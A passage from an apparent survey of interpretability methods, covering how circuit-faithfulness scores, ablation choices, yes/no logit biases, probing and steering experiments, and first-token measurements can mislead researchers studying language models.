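| Gemma 2 2B | 3.20 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
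| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

A CPR of 3.20 means that the circuits' average faithfulness was 320%. Their faithfulness is therefore at least 2.20 away from 1 on average, so they can't be the circuits that gave Gemma a CMD of 0.04. The method must have produced two sets of circuits, presumably by ranking connections by their helpful effect for one score and by the size of their effect for the other. The claim "EAP-IG finds good circuits" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which set it means. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly the best and that the winner seems to depend on the score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares methods on Llama 3.1 by CMD, which measures only how closely their circuits imitate the model.

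A method can also get a low CMD even if it does badly on small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. Circuit size is plotted on a linear scale from 0 to 100%, so circuits with at most 5% of the connections account for only 5% of the area. If a method's circuits kept none of the behaviour up to that size and matched the model perfectly beyond it, its CMD would be about 0.05. *Slaying the Hydra* addresses this by giving small circuits more weight.

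As an independent check, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task. They then measured how often each method ranked a connection from this circuit above one from outside it, where chance would give 0.5. Another version of EAP-IG did best, at 0.81. Patching each connection separately scored 0.28, although it had the lowest CMD on GPT-2 small, at 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss how they work together.

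### How the ablation method changes the score

All these scores depend on how the investigator disables the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues kept Wang and colleagues' circuit fixed and varied the test:

- Wang and colleagues had replaced the whole output of each head outside the circuit. Replacing individual connections instead, so that a head's real output reaches some later components but not others, gave much higher scores.
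- Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies, and keeping its heads active everywhere while disabling the others everywhere, also gave lower scores.
- Using more sentences to calculate the average gave higher scores.

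The original test gave 87%, but some variants gave more than 100% and others less than 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and the variant that best matches this description had a median well above 100%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies of circuits and causal effects and found that no two used the same procedure. If one paper reports a score of 87% and another reports 95%, readers therefore can't tell from the scores which circuit is better.

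Part of the variation arises because different replacement methods test different things. In another test, a model had to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When everything was replaced by averages, it was right about a third of the time, as if guessing. When everything was replaced by activations from an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations favour the wrong answer. A circuit then has to overcome that influence, which is harder than supplying missing information.

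Miller and colleagues make the same point with a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its task is to output the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection serves only to carry each character's position to a later head. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit needs it. Replacing it with the value from another input makes no difference, because the positions are the same in every input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, but the three search methods it tested replace activations with those from other inputs, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

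The choice of ablation therefore affects what the circuit has to explain, much as the choice of foil does. If researchers replace everything outside the indirect object circuit with zeros, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name. Averages over similar sentences already lead the model to predict a name, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. Researchers can report results under more than one method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does by repeating its main experiments with averages in place of zeros.

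### Different circuits with similar scores

A high score would be more convincing if a repeated search found the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why it might not. A search uses a limited sample of prompts, so another sample may give a different circuit. The result may also depend on the investigator's choices, such as how to corrupt the prompts. The study measures the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 1,000 connections that share 500 have an index of 500 / 1,500, or 0.33.

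To test the effect of sampling, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks, from a pool of about 10,000, and searched for a circuit on each set. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Their own method, CEAP, found more similar circuits across the four sets than EAP-IG did, but the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful. The faithfulness scores therefore didn't show that EAP-IG's circuits depended more on the sample. Wu and colleagues also found that the models use distinct circuits for different sentence templates, so they searched for a separate circuit for each template.

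One team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe tried to remove the unstable parts by recalculating the connections' effects on resampled prompts and dropping those that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. This, together with other changes to how the team selected connections, gave some of the best CMDs in the competition. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, the team did worse than the version of EAP-IG in the table above, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14.

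Comparing a circuit with random ones doesn't show which of several good circuits is right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. This test is easy to pass because a random set will often fail to connect the relevant words to the output. Two circuits that share only a third of their connections could both pass. A stricter test would compare the circuit with others of the same size that score equally well, to see which connections they all include.

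## Saying "yes" and judging that something is so

Even a circuit that perfectly reproduces a yes-or-no preference explains only why the model prefers one word to the other. The model may prefer "Yes" because it judges the proposition to be true, but it may also be biased towards the word "Yes" or towards whichever option the prompt lists first. All of these raise the same logit, so a single logit difference can't distinguish them.

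### What a negated question separates

Suppose a prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, and ends with "Is the answer correct? Answer Yes or No." The yes-no preference is +3. The investigator then asks "Is the answer incorrect?" about the same answer. If the preference reflected only the model's judgment, it would be −3, but suppose it is +1.

Write J for the contribution of the judgment that the answer is correct, and b for the yes-bias, the lean towards "Yes" whatever the question. If the two simply add up, then

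"correct?": J + b = 3

"incorrect?": −J + b = 1

Half the difference between the two lines gives J = 1, and half their sum gives b = 2. Two thirds of the original preference was therefore bias, and the model would answer "Yes" to both questions.

The bias of 2 may come partly from the word "Yes" and partly from its position, because "Yes" comes first in "Answer Yes or No". To separate the two, the investigator can ask both questions again with "Answer No or Yes". If the preferences are now +2 and 0, J is still 1 but b has fallen to 1. A lean towards the first option raises b in the first order and lowers it by the same amount in the second, so the word accounts for 1.5 of the original bias, the average of the two values of b, and the position accounts for the other 0.5.

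The table shows which way each tendency would push the yes-no preference when the proposed answer is right.

| Tendency | "Correct?" Yes or No | "Incorrect?" Yes or No | "Correct?" No or Yes | "Incorrect?" No or Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the answer right | + | − | + | − |
| Leans towards "Yes" | + | + | + | + |
| Leans towards the first option | + | + | − | − |
| Judges the answer right but misses the negation | + | + | + | + |

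The second and fourth rows are the same, so a model that treats "incorrect" as "correct" looks as if it has a yes-bias. Wrong answers distinguish the two, because a model that misses the negation would prefer "No" in all four columns, while a model with a yes-bias would still lean towards "Yes".

None of these questions can distinguish a tendency to say the word "Yes" from a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. To distinguish them, the investigator has to replace the words, for example with "Answer A for yes or B for no", and then swap the letters. After the swap, a tendency to affirm favours B instead of A, while a preference for a particular letter stays the same.

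The same arithmetic works for interventions. A steering vector that raises the yes-no preference by 2 on both "correct?" and "incorrect?" has pushed the model towards "Yes", while one that raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2 has changed something closer to the judgment. A central question in the dispute over injected thoughts is whether steering merely causes a yes-bias.

### Word, position and affirmation in ten models

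Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these factors independently in 1.35 million trials. The trials cover twenty moral dilemmas and ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most with more than one reasoning setting. In each dilemma, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Huang counted the models' sampled answers instead of reading logits.

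The basic pair of questions is "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE", followed by the same description of the first course of action. Answering "yes" to one endorses the same course as answering "no" to the other, so a model with a consistent view should do both equally often. The bias is

b = share of "yes" to "approve" − share of "no" to "oppose"

A model that answers "yes" to "approve" 5% of the time and "no" to "oppose" 95% of the time has a bias of −0.90. It almost always says "no", whichever question it is asked.

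Huang then reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no". Half the sum of the two biases is the lean towards the word "yes", and half their difference is the lean towards whichever option comes first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 with "yes" first, and the published components imply about −0.48 with "no" first. The model therefore leaned away from "yes" by about 0.70 and away from the first option by about 0.21.

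Huang asked the same questions with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, to isolate the lean towards affirming. These prompts have eight versions, which vary the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order. The table compares three models, all without reasoning. Negative numbers mean a lean towards "no", the last option or rejecting.

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Affirming, with A and B |
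|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models strongly favor the word "no" and the last option, but show no clear tendency to affirm or reject when letters replace the words. Sonnet often gave unusable replies, so its last figure rests on only 11 dilemmas. GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but with letters it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, averaged over questions that should balance out. It showed the same bias with other pairs of labels, such as 1 and 2.

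Huang concludes that the model with the largest hidden bias passes the usual test, which only flips the question. But Luna's result is puzzling because "yes" also affirms, so a lean towards affirming should show up in the word column. That column is −0.03, so either Luna has an offsetting lean of about 0.45 against the word "yes", or the letter prompts produce a lean towards affirming that ordinary yes-or-no prompts don't.

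A follow-up in Huang's supplement suggests that Luna's +0.42 depends on the pair of verbs and is not a fixed trait of the model. Huang replaced the whole question instead of changing one verb, so that each pair asked about two opposite actions. Luna's lean towards affirming fell from about +0.4 to between +0.07 and +0.13, depending on the labels, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. On yes-or-no questions, Luna had shown almost no lean before, but now showed one of −0.29, towards "no".

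One possible reason is that "approve" and "oppose" aren't exact opposites. Someone may neither approve nor oppose a terrible but necessary act, and could answer "no" to both without contradiction. Huang replies that the models committed to one course in 97.5% of cases when they could answer freely. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since choosing a course under pressure is not the same as approving of it. Fewer answers fall between "correct" and "incorrect", at least for questions with one definite answer.

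### Why the same bias can disappear

A bias can be hard to see in sampled answers when the model has a firm view on the question, because shifting the logit difference barely changes the probabilities when one answer is already nearly certain.

Huang corrects for this with a separate measure of each model's view. The models rated how acceptable each course was on numerical scales, in 24 versions of the question, and Huang used the difference θ between the two courses' ratings to fit

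ln(p / (1 − p)) = (θ ± m) / s

Here p is the probability of endorsing the first course, m is the bias in rating units, and s measures how gradually the answer changes as the ratings change. The left side is a log-odds, so m / s is the bias in nats.

The fit separates two models that both seemed nearly unbiased. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, yet its fitted word bias was near zero. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. Its fit suggests a lean of 1.2 nats towards "no" and 0.4 nats towards the first option, which were hidden by firm views and partial cancellation. These estimates are rough because only three dilemmas were informative.

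Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably remove the bias either. It brought Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero, but Luna's stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at three reasoning settings, while its lean towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Flipping the question alone would not have revealed that drop.

Researchers who just want a model's view can avoid yes and no. Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify the replies. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings across models. But free text is harder to use for studying a model's internals, because no single token's logit expresses the decision.

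### A predictor that fails when the question changes

Another option is to look for the judgment inside the model, before the model expresses it as a word. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with four openly available models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. Each model first answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers then showed the model one of its own answers and asked, "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No."

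They took the final-layer residual stream just before the reply and averaged it separately over right and wrong answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the position of a new example along it predicts whether the answer is right. They scored this predictor by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gets 0.5, a perfect predictor gets 1, and one that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

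AUROC depends only on how the examples rank, so a yes-bias that adds the same amount to every yes-no preference doesn't change it. But AUROC can fall below 0.5 if the model misses a negation.

The table gives the average AUROC when the question changes from "correct?" to "incorrect?". For the model's own answer, the score is the logit of the word that means "correct" minus the logit of the word that means "incorrect".

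| Score | "Correct?" | "Incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own logit difference | 0.788 | 0.665 |
| Predictor fitted on "correct?" | 0.815 | 0.650 |
| The same, without expression directions | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Predictor fitted on the question shown | 0.815 | 0.805 |

Negating the question makes both the model's answer and the predictor much less reliable. But a new predictor fitted on the negated question reaches 0.805, so the information about correctness is still there.

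A toy example shows why the old predictor fails. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, one for the judgment (+1 for right, −1 for wrong) and one for the next word (+1 for "Yes", −1 for "No"). When the question is "correct?", the two always match, so the predictor adds them.

| Answer and question | Judgment | Word | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, "correct?" | +1 | +1 | +2 |
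| Wrong, "correct?" | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Right, "incorrect?" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, "incorrect?" | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Under "incorrect?", the coordinates cancel and the predictor can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the word coordinate were larger than the judgment coordinate, the predictor would rank wrong answers above right ones.

The example also shows how to repair the predictor. Subtracting one residual stream from the other, for the same answer under both questions, cancels the judgment coordinate and leaves only a difference along the word coordinate. Removing the word coordinate from the predictor leaves only the judgment, which works for both questions.

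Jang and colleagues did this with real residual streams. They subtracted the streams for the same input under different instructions and found the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. They typically kept eight, whose span they call the expression subspace, and removed them from the predictor's direction. About half of the squared length of the predictor's direction lay in this subspace. Removing eight random directions instead had no effect.

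Finding the expression directions requires no labels for right and wrong answers, though fitting the original predictor does. To find the directions, the researchers left out the negated correctness question but included negated questions from two other tasks, on whether one statement follows from another and whether a response is safe. When they used only differences between response formats, such as "Yes/No" and "A/B", the repaired predictor reached 0.733 instead of 0.802. The repair therefore carries over to a negated question that was left out, but it relies on including other negated questions.

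### When the answer fails and when the predictor fails

The averages combine two opposite kinds of failure, which are easiest to see in individual cases. The table shows AUROC for one model on trivia questions and for another on exam questions from many subjects.

| Score and question | Qwen2.5-14B, trivia | Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Own logit difference, "correct?" | 0.855 | 0.757 |
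| Own logit difference, "incorrect?" | 0.853 | 0.351 |
| Predictor, "correct?" | 0.859 | 0.779 |
| Predictor, "incorrect?" | 0.174 | 0.733 |
| Repaired predictor, "incorrect?" | 0.829 | 0.767 |

The larger model handles the negation well and switches its "Yes" and "No" answers, so the original predictor, which relied partly on those words, ranks most pairs backwards. The smaller model mostly fails to switch, so its answers are worse than chance, but the original predictor still works because "Yes" tends to go with right answers. The repaired predictor works for both models. An investigator who saw only the smaller model's answers might conclude that it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

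Benchmark labels show whether an answer is right, not whether the model judges it to be right. Jang and colleagues therefore also fitted a predictor to the models' own answers to "correct?". After the repair, they applied it to the residual streams under "incorrect?". It still predicted the model's answer to "correct?" with a median AUROC of 0.92, but it predicted the judgment expressed by the answer to "incorrect?" with a median of only 0.68. Depending on the model and the subject, the two answers expressed the same judgment in 22% to 90% of cases. Where they conflicted, the repaired predictor agreed with the answer to "correct?" at 0.95. This is good evidence that many of the conflicts come from putting the judgment into words, not from a change in the judgment itself.

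The predictor might instead rely on a cue such as the question's difficulty, since models are more often wrong on hard questions. This is a real possibility because the AUROC was already 0.741 before the model saw any request to judge the answer. In another test, the researchers used one right and one wrong answer to each question, both from the benchmarks themselves, so difficulty alone couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The repaired predictor still reached 0.827 under "incorrect?", against 0.518 for the original.

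Relabelled questions are useful controls too, but some are much harder for the model than others. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "A" and "B" barely affected the original predictor. When the prompt said that "No" means correct and "Yes" means incorrect, the predictor's AUROC fell to 0.640, and the repair raised it to 0.781. Llama 3.1 8B's own answers scored 0.479 on these prompts, about the same as guessing. A negative result on such a prompt may only mean that the model can't follow the instruction.

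### What steering adds

A predictor shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, one hidden unit tracked the input perfectly but had no effect on the output. Jang and colleagues therefore steered the model by adding the original predictor's direction to the residual stream three quarters of the way through the model. They measured how much this changed the logit difference, which is the logit of the response that means "correct" minus the logit of the one that means "incorrect". One unit of steering is one standard deviation of the natural variation along the direction.

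| Response format | Change per unit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" means correct, "No" incorrect | 2.39 |
| "A" means correct, "B" incorrect | 1.30 |
| "B" means correct, "A" incorrect | 0.46 |

Random directions changed the logit difference by less than 0.001, and directions fitted to shuffled labels changed it by at most 0.005. The effect therefore depends on this particular direction. It also appears when the answers are letters, so it isn't just a push towards the word "Yes".

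If the direction affected only the judgment, though, swapping the letters shouldn't matter. The arithmetic from the negated question also applies here. Half the sum of the last two rows is 0.88, the push towards "correct" whichever letter expresses it. Half the difference is 0.42, the push towards the letter "A". Steering halfway through the model gives 0.61 and 0.49 for the two letter formats, so the push towards "correct" is 0.55 and the push towards "A" is only 0.06. At nine tenths of the model's depth, steering towards "correct" slightly lowers the logit difference when "B" means correct. The direction seems to become more closely tied to particular responses in later layers.

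This fits how the predictor performed at different depths. Halfway through the model, its AUROC was 0.786 for "correct?" and 0.783 for "incorrect?". Nine tenths of the way through, it was 0.813 and 0.632. Information about the answer can be read before the difference between the two questions starts to interfere with it.

Steering had a much smaller effect on the model's answers than on the logit difference. Going from one unit against the direction to one unit along it changed the logit difference by about 4.8 under "Yes/No", which multiplies the odds by more than 100. The share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points. On most questions, the model's preference must have been too strong for this amount of steering to reverse.

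Jang and colleagues also did not run the most important test of the separation between judgment and expression. They steered with the original direction, which mixes the two, instead of the repaired one. To show that the model uses the isolated judgment, they could remove it from the residual stream and check whether the model's answers still distinguish right from wrong. They could also steer with it and check whether the yes-no preference moves in opposite directions under "correct?" and "incorrect?". They acknowledge that they have separated judgment and expression in the residual stream but have not identified the mechanism that connects them.

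Separating a model's saying "yes" from its judging that something is so requires data in which one occurs without the other. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) describes a similar problem in research on social bias. To find attention heads that produce such bias, some methods ask a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. The scoring rule counts a reply as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines. When Alam asked for one short sentence, the label "unfair" and the mention of a group coincided in 59 of 60 replies. The heads' scores correlated with the label at 0.69, but they could equally well have tracked whether the reply named a group. Reply length had looked like another explanation when Alam pooled different prompts, but it explained only 1% of the variation among the short replies. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the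 scoring rule ties the label to the wording. An investigator would need fair replies that name a group and unfair ones that don't, together with a rule that scores them correctly.

### What the two logits leave out

Even with the right control questions, the logits of "Yes" and "No" contain only a small part of what the model represents. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much is missing in three models that take images and text. They showed each model a computer-generated scene with three to ten simple objects and asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a yellow sphere. They also made noisy or blurred versions of the images.

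They then trained small neural networks to recover facts about the image, either from the residual stream or from just the two logits. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen3-VL, using the best layer of the residual stream.

| Property | Chance | "Yes" and "No" logits | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise or blur | 33% | 55% | 100% |
| Colour of the object in question | 12% | 16% | 83% |
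| Size of that object | 50% | 59% | 89% |
| Shapes of the other objects | 50% | 50% | 81% |

The two logits contain almost no information about the object's colour, although many of the questions mention it, and no measurable information about the shapes of the other objects. A patch could therefore change much of what the model represents about a scene without changing its yes-no preference. Researchers who measure only that preference would conclude that the patched component does nothing.

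Some of the missing information is elsewhere in the output. Accuracy for the object's colour rose to 84% with the 30 to 40 highest logits, about the same as for the residual stream. Accuracy fell back to chance with much larger sets, even though they include everything in the smaller sets. The small networks must have failed to find information that was there, so low accuracy doesn't prove that information is absent. Such a failure is less likely with only two logits as input.

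Noise is the property best preserved in the two logits, probably because it changes the answer. As the images got worse, the models shifted towards "No". On the worst images that did contain the object, their accuracy fell towards 0%, whereas guessing would give 50%. A lower yes-no preference can therefore mean that the model has found no yellow sphere or that it can't see the image clearly. Asking "Is the image free of yellow spheres?" would help detect a general lean towards "No", but finding out whether the model can see the image requires a separate question.

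## The next token and the answer the model gives

The logits of "Yes" and "No" describe a single position, usually the first token of the model's reply. The reply may begin with some other word, contain a refusal, or give an answer only after a page of reasoning. The preference at the first token can therefore differ from the answer a reader would find in the full reply.

### Answer mass

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1. The logit difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the probabilities are 0.0009 and 0.0001, the difference is still 2.2, but the model will almost surely write neither word next.

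The total probability of the answers under comparison is the answer mass. It is 1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. With m for the answer mass and d for the logit difference,

p_yes = m / (1 + e^(−d)) and p_no = m / (1 + e^d)

so these two numbers together contain everything the output says about the two words. Another simple check is to compare the answers with their strongest rival. In their study of multiple-choice questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues plotted the highest score of any other token next to the scores of the answer letters, which shows the layer at which the letters overtake the rest of the vocabulary.

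The answer mass can be extremely small even when the prompt asks for one of the permitted answers. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question that ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right if they saw only a short note about the passage. The prompt allowed five replies, from 10 to 90. Qwen3-4B usually began by answering the multiple-choice question. Its most likely first token was a letter on 98% of prompts, and the five numbers had a median mass of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, although software that compares only those numbers would still return a forecast.

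Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader answered correctly, with an average AUROC of 0.49. When the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median probability mass rose above 0.99 and the AUROC rose to 0.62. The forecasts were still weak, and their average squared error was slightly higher than that of always predicting 50%.

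A second test in the same study had a different result. The software library lm-polygraph estimates a model's confidence by showing it a question and a proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reading the probability of the token "True". On the Qwen3 models, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was below one in ten million. The table shows how well three scores separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and TriviaQA (trivia questions).

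| Score | AUROC, MMLU | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of "True" | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| "True" against "False" | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| "A" against "B", after "The possible answer is (" | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The score in the middle row ranks answers in the same order as the logit difference. It does well even though the model is about to write something else. The log probability of "True" also depends on the logits of all the other tokens, but this dependence cancels when one of the two log probabilities is subtracted from the other.

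So answer mass alone doesn't show whether a logit difference is meaningful or useful. In the forecasting test, deleting the quoted instruction also raised the Qwen3 models' mass to nearly 1, but the forecasts were worse than those from the prepared opening. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring the mass, letting the model continue freely on some prompts to see what it writes, and then testing the score against what it is supposed to predict.

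### Several spellings of one answer

Some of the missing mass may belong to other spellings. A model that is about to write "yes" or "YES" gives little probability to "Yes", so an investigator may want to treat all the spellings as one answer. The obvious ways to combine them are to add their probabilities or to average their logits, and the two can disagree about which answer the model prefers. Here is an example with invented logits:

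| | Capitalised | Lower case | All capitals | Average logit | Log of summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10.0 |
| "No" | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 8.3 |
| Difference | 2 | −5 | −3 | −2 | 1.7 |

Adding the probabilities gives a difference of 1.7, so a reply is about five times as likely to begin with some form of "Yes" as with some form of "No". Averaging the logits gives −2, which suggests a preference for "No". The average gives an unlikely token such as "YES" as much weight as a likely one, as it does with the years in the greater-than task.

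Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, average the logits of six spellings for each of "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect", and record the six averages at every layer. A small network trained on these averages classified statements as true or false with 90.7% accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, about as accurate as a network given the full residual stream at one layer. The study has not been peer reviewed and doesn't compare averages with summed probabilities. Averaging may do little harm there because the trained network can learn to correct for spellings that are always unlikely, but an investigator who reads the sign of the logit difference directly has no such correction.

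One advantage of averaging several logits is that the result is still the dot product of the residual stream with one vector, so direct logit attribution works as before. The logarithm of a sum of probabilities is harder to split into contributions from each model component.

When a prompt ends with "Answer:", the space that follows can belong to either the prompt or the answer token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that this choice changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed which of 15 models came first on MMLU. Some tokenisers split a space from the word after it, so "Yes" and "No" with a space in front would both start with the same token, and their logit difference at that position would be exactly zero. Guo and colleagues found this problem with a set of five numerical ratings. Adding a space before each rating raised the answer mass on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99, but only because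 all five then began with the space.

The worry about competing spellings goes back to studies that scored whole phrases. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked models what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option was "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which wasn't listed. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than "puddle", even if the model gives more total probability to answers that mean a bath. To correct this, they divided each option's probability after the full question by its probability after a short generic prompt. On one set of science questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58%, although it lowered accuracy on a few other tasks. For the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", the same correction subtracts the difference measured without the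 question.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when other spellings cannot change the result. Even if all the remaining probability belonged to the losing answer, the winner would stay ahead as long as

1 − m < p_winner − p_loser

With a logit difference of 2.2, the two answers split the mass 90 to 10, so the gap is 0.8m and the condition holds if m is above 0.56. With a difference of 0.2, m must be above 0.91. The study also found that listing the options in the prompt greatly raised their mass, but it made some models less accurate, including OPT 30B, a model trained only to predict the next token.

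### When the written answer differs

Counting every spelling still doesn't show what comes after the first token. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six instruction-tuned models, comparing the option letter that had the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. The table shows the MMLU results when the prompt asked for a single letter.

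| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods' accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, but their answers differ on 15% of questions. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that the methods agree on any particular question.

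On 414 survey questions about public issues, disagreement between Llama 2 7B's first-token choice and its written answer reached 66%. Refusals were a major cause, since the model declined to answer about half of the questions. Other replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure", so the answer letters were compared at a position where the model wasn't going to write one. The prompt could also distort the first-token choice. When it included a sample answer, "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers also change less than first-token choices when a question is reworded.

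The first token can match one of the allowed answers but differ from the answer the model goes on to give. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is "A" but the answer is C. Similarly, a yes-or-no experiment would count "No doubt about it" as "No", even when the phrase means yes.

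They tried to prevent this by beginning the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On MMLU, this raised the share of questions where the most likely first token was an option letter from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. When they compared only the option letters, the opening raised accuracy from 63% to 68% for Llama and from 34% to 72% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Without the opening, then, Llama's letters were informative even when it was about to write something else, while Gemma's were barely better than guesses.

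The disagreement rates in the table are a poor guide to current models, because they come from models released in 2023 and fell with size in the Llama family. Newer results suggest that the underlying problem remains. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, yet solves nearly as many when forced to open with one of its less likely tokens. Evidently, a very strong preference at the first token can reflect how the model starts its response and have little to do with the answer.

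*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studies answers that are names or short phrases. In 128 cases, Qwen3.5-9B gave a wrong answer even though tokens that begin the right answer had at least 20% of the probability. Other replies began correctly and then went wrong, such as "Adam Lambert" when the answer was "Adam Smith".

Outsiders can't make these comparisons for many commercial models. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and that Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 did not offer them.

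### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model is asked "Is 27 × 43 equal to 1,161?", its first token will probably begin the reasoning, so "Yes" and "No" will have almost no probability at that position. An investigator can get a usable preference by closing the reasoning section at once, or by starting the reply with "Answer:". Either method measures what the model would say without written reasoning.

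A model that has to answer at once may use a different computation from the one it normally uses. When it multiplies 27 × 43 in writing, it can work out 27 × 40 = 1,080 and 27 × 3 = 81, then read both results back and add them. To answer at once, it must do everything within a fixed number of layers, and it might check only the last digit or the rough size of the product. Patching would then find the components that do this check, which may play no part when the model multiplies in writing.

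Step-by-step reasoning also changes some of the model's answers. *Mind the Gap* reports that it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 64% to 70%, so it must have changed at least 6% of the model's answers.

The investigator can also interrupt the reasoning after each step and force an answer, a method known as early answering. If the preference jumps from 0 to 5 after the model writes "27 × 3 = 81", that step probably mattered. But the measurement shows only the answer the model would give if stopped there. The model may not have settled on an answer, and might have gone on to find a mistake.

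After the model has written out its reasoning, its preference for yes or no is usually strong and easy to read. If the text ends with "so the product is 1,161", attention heads that copy this conclusion may account for most of the logit difference. That explanation of the final token would be accurate but would leave out the multiplication, which happened many tokens earlier.

The final preference also depends on which reasoning the model happened to write. Its overall chance of answering "Yes" is an average over all the chains of reasoning r that it might produce:

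P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes | r)

Suppose 90% of chains end with a preference of +2 and 10% with −20. The average is −0.2, which looks like a slight lean towards "No", but the model would answer "Yes" 79% of the time. As with spellings, averaging logits gives too much weight to extreme values.

### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

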